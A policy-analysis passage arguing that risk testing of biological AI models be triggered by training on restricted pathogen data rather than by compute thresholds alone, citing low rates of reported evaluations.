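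Developers are also poorly prepared for such tests. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a reported risk evaluation, and most of those are frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, just 1.4% have any documented safeguards. A rule requiring tests of every biological model would fall mainly on small academic groups with no experience of such testing, so it would need a less demanding way to decide which models to test.

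Under a trigger based on training data, a developer who used restricted pathogen data would have to report the model and have it tested, whatever its size. Developers know what data they plan to use before they start training, so the rule would be about as easy to apply in advance as a compute threshold. It would also cover fine-tuning, which a compute threshold almost always misses, and mixed models in which biological data make up a small share of the total.

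The evidence from ESM3 and Evo 2 suggests that the best first filter for sequence models is whether they were trained on restricted data, followed by safe capability tests for the few models it flags. This filter would not stop someone from secretly training on viral data that are already public, and it depends on regulators defining the restricted data precisely. Compute would still be useful as a second trigger for very large models, in case they gain dangerous abilities from data that seemed harmless.
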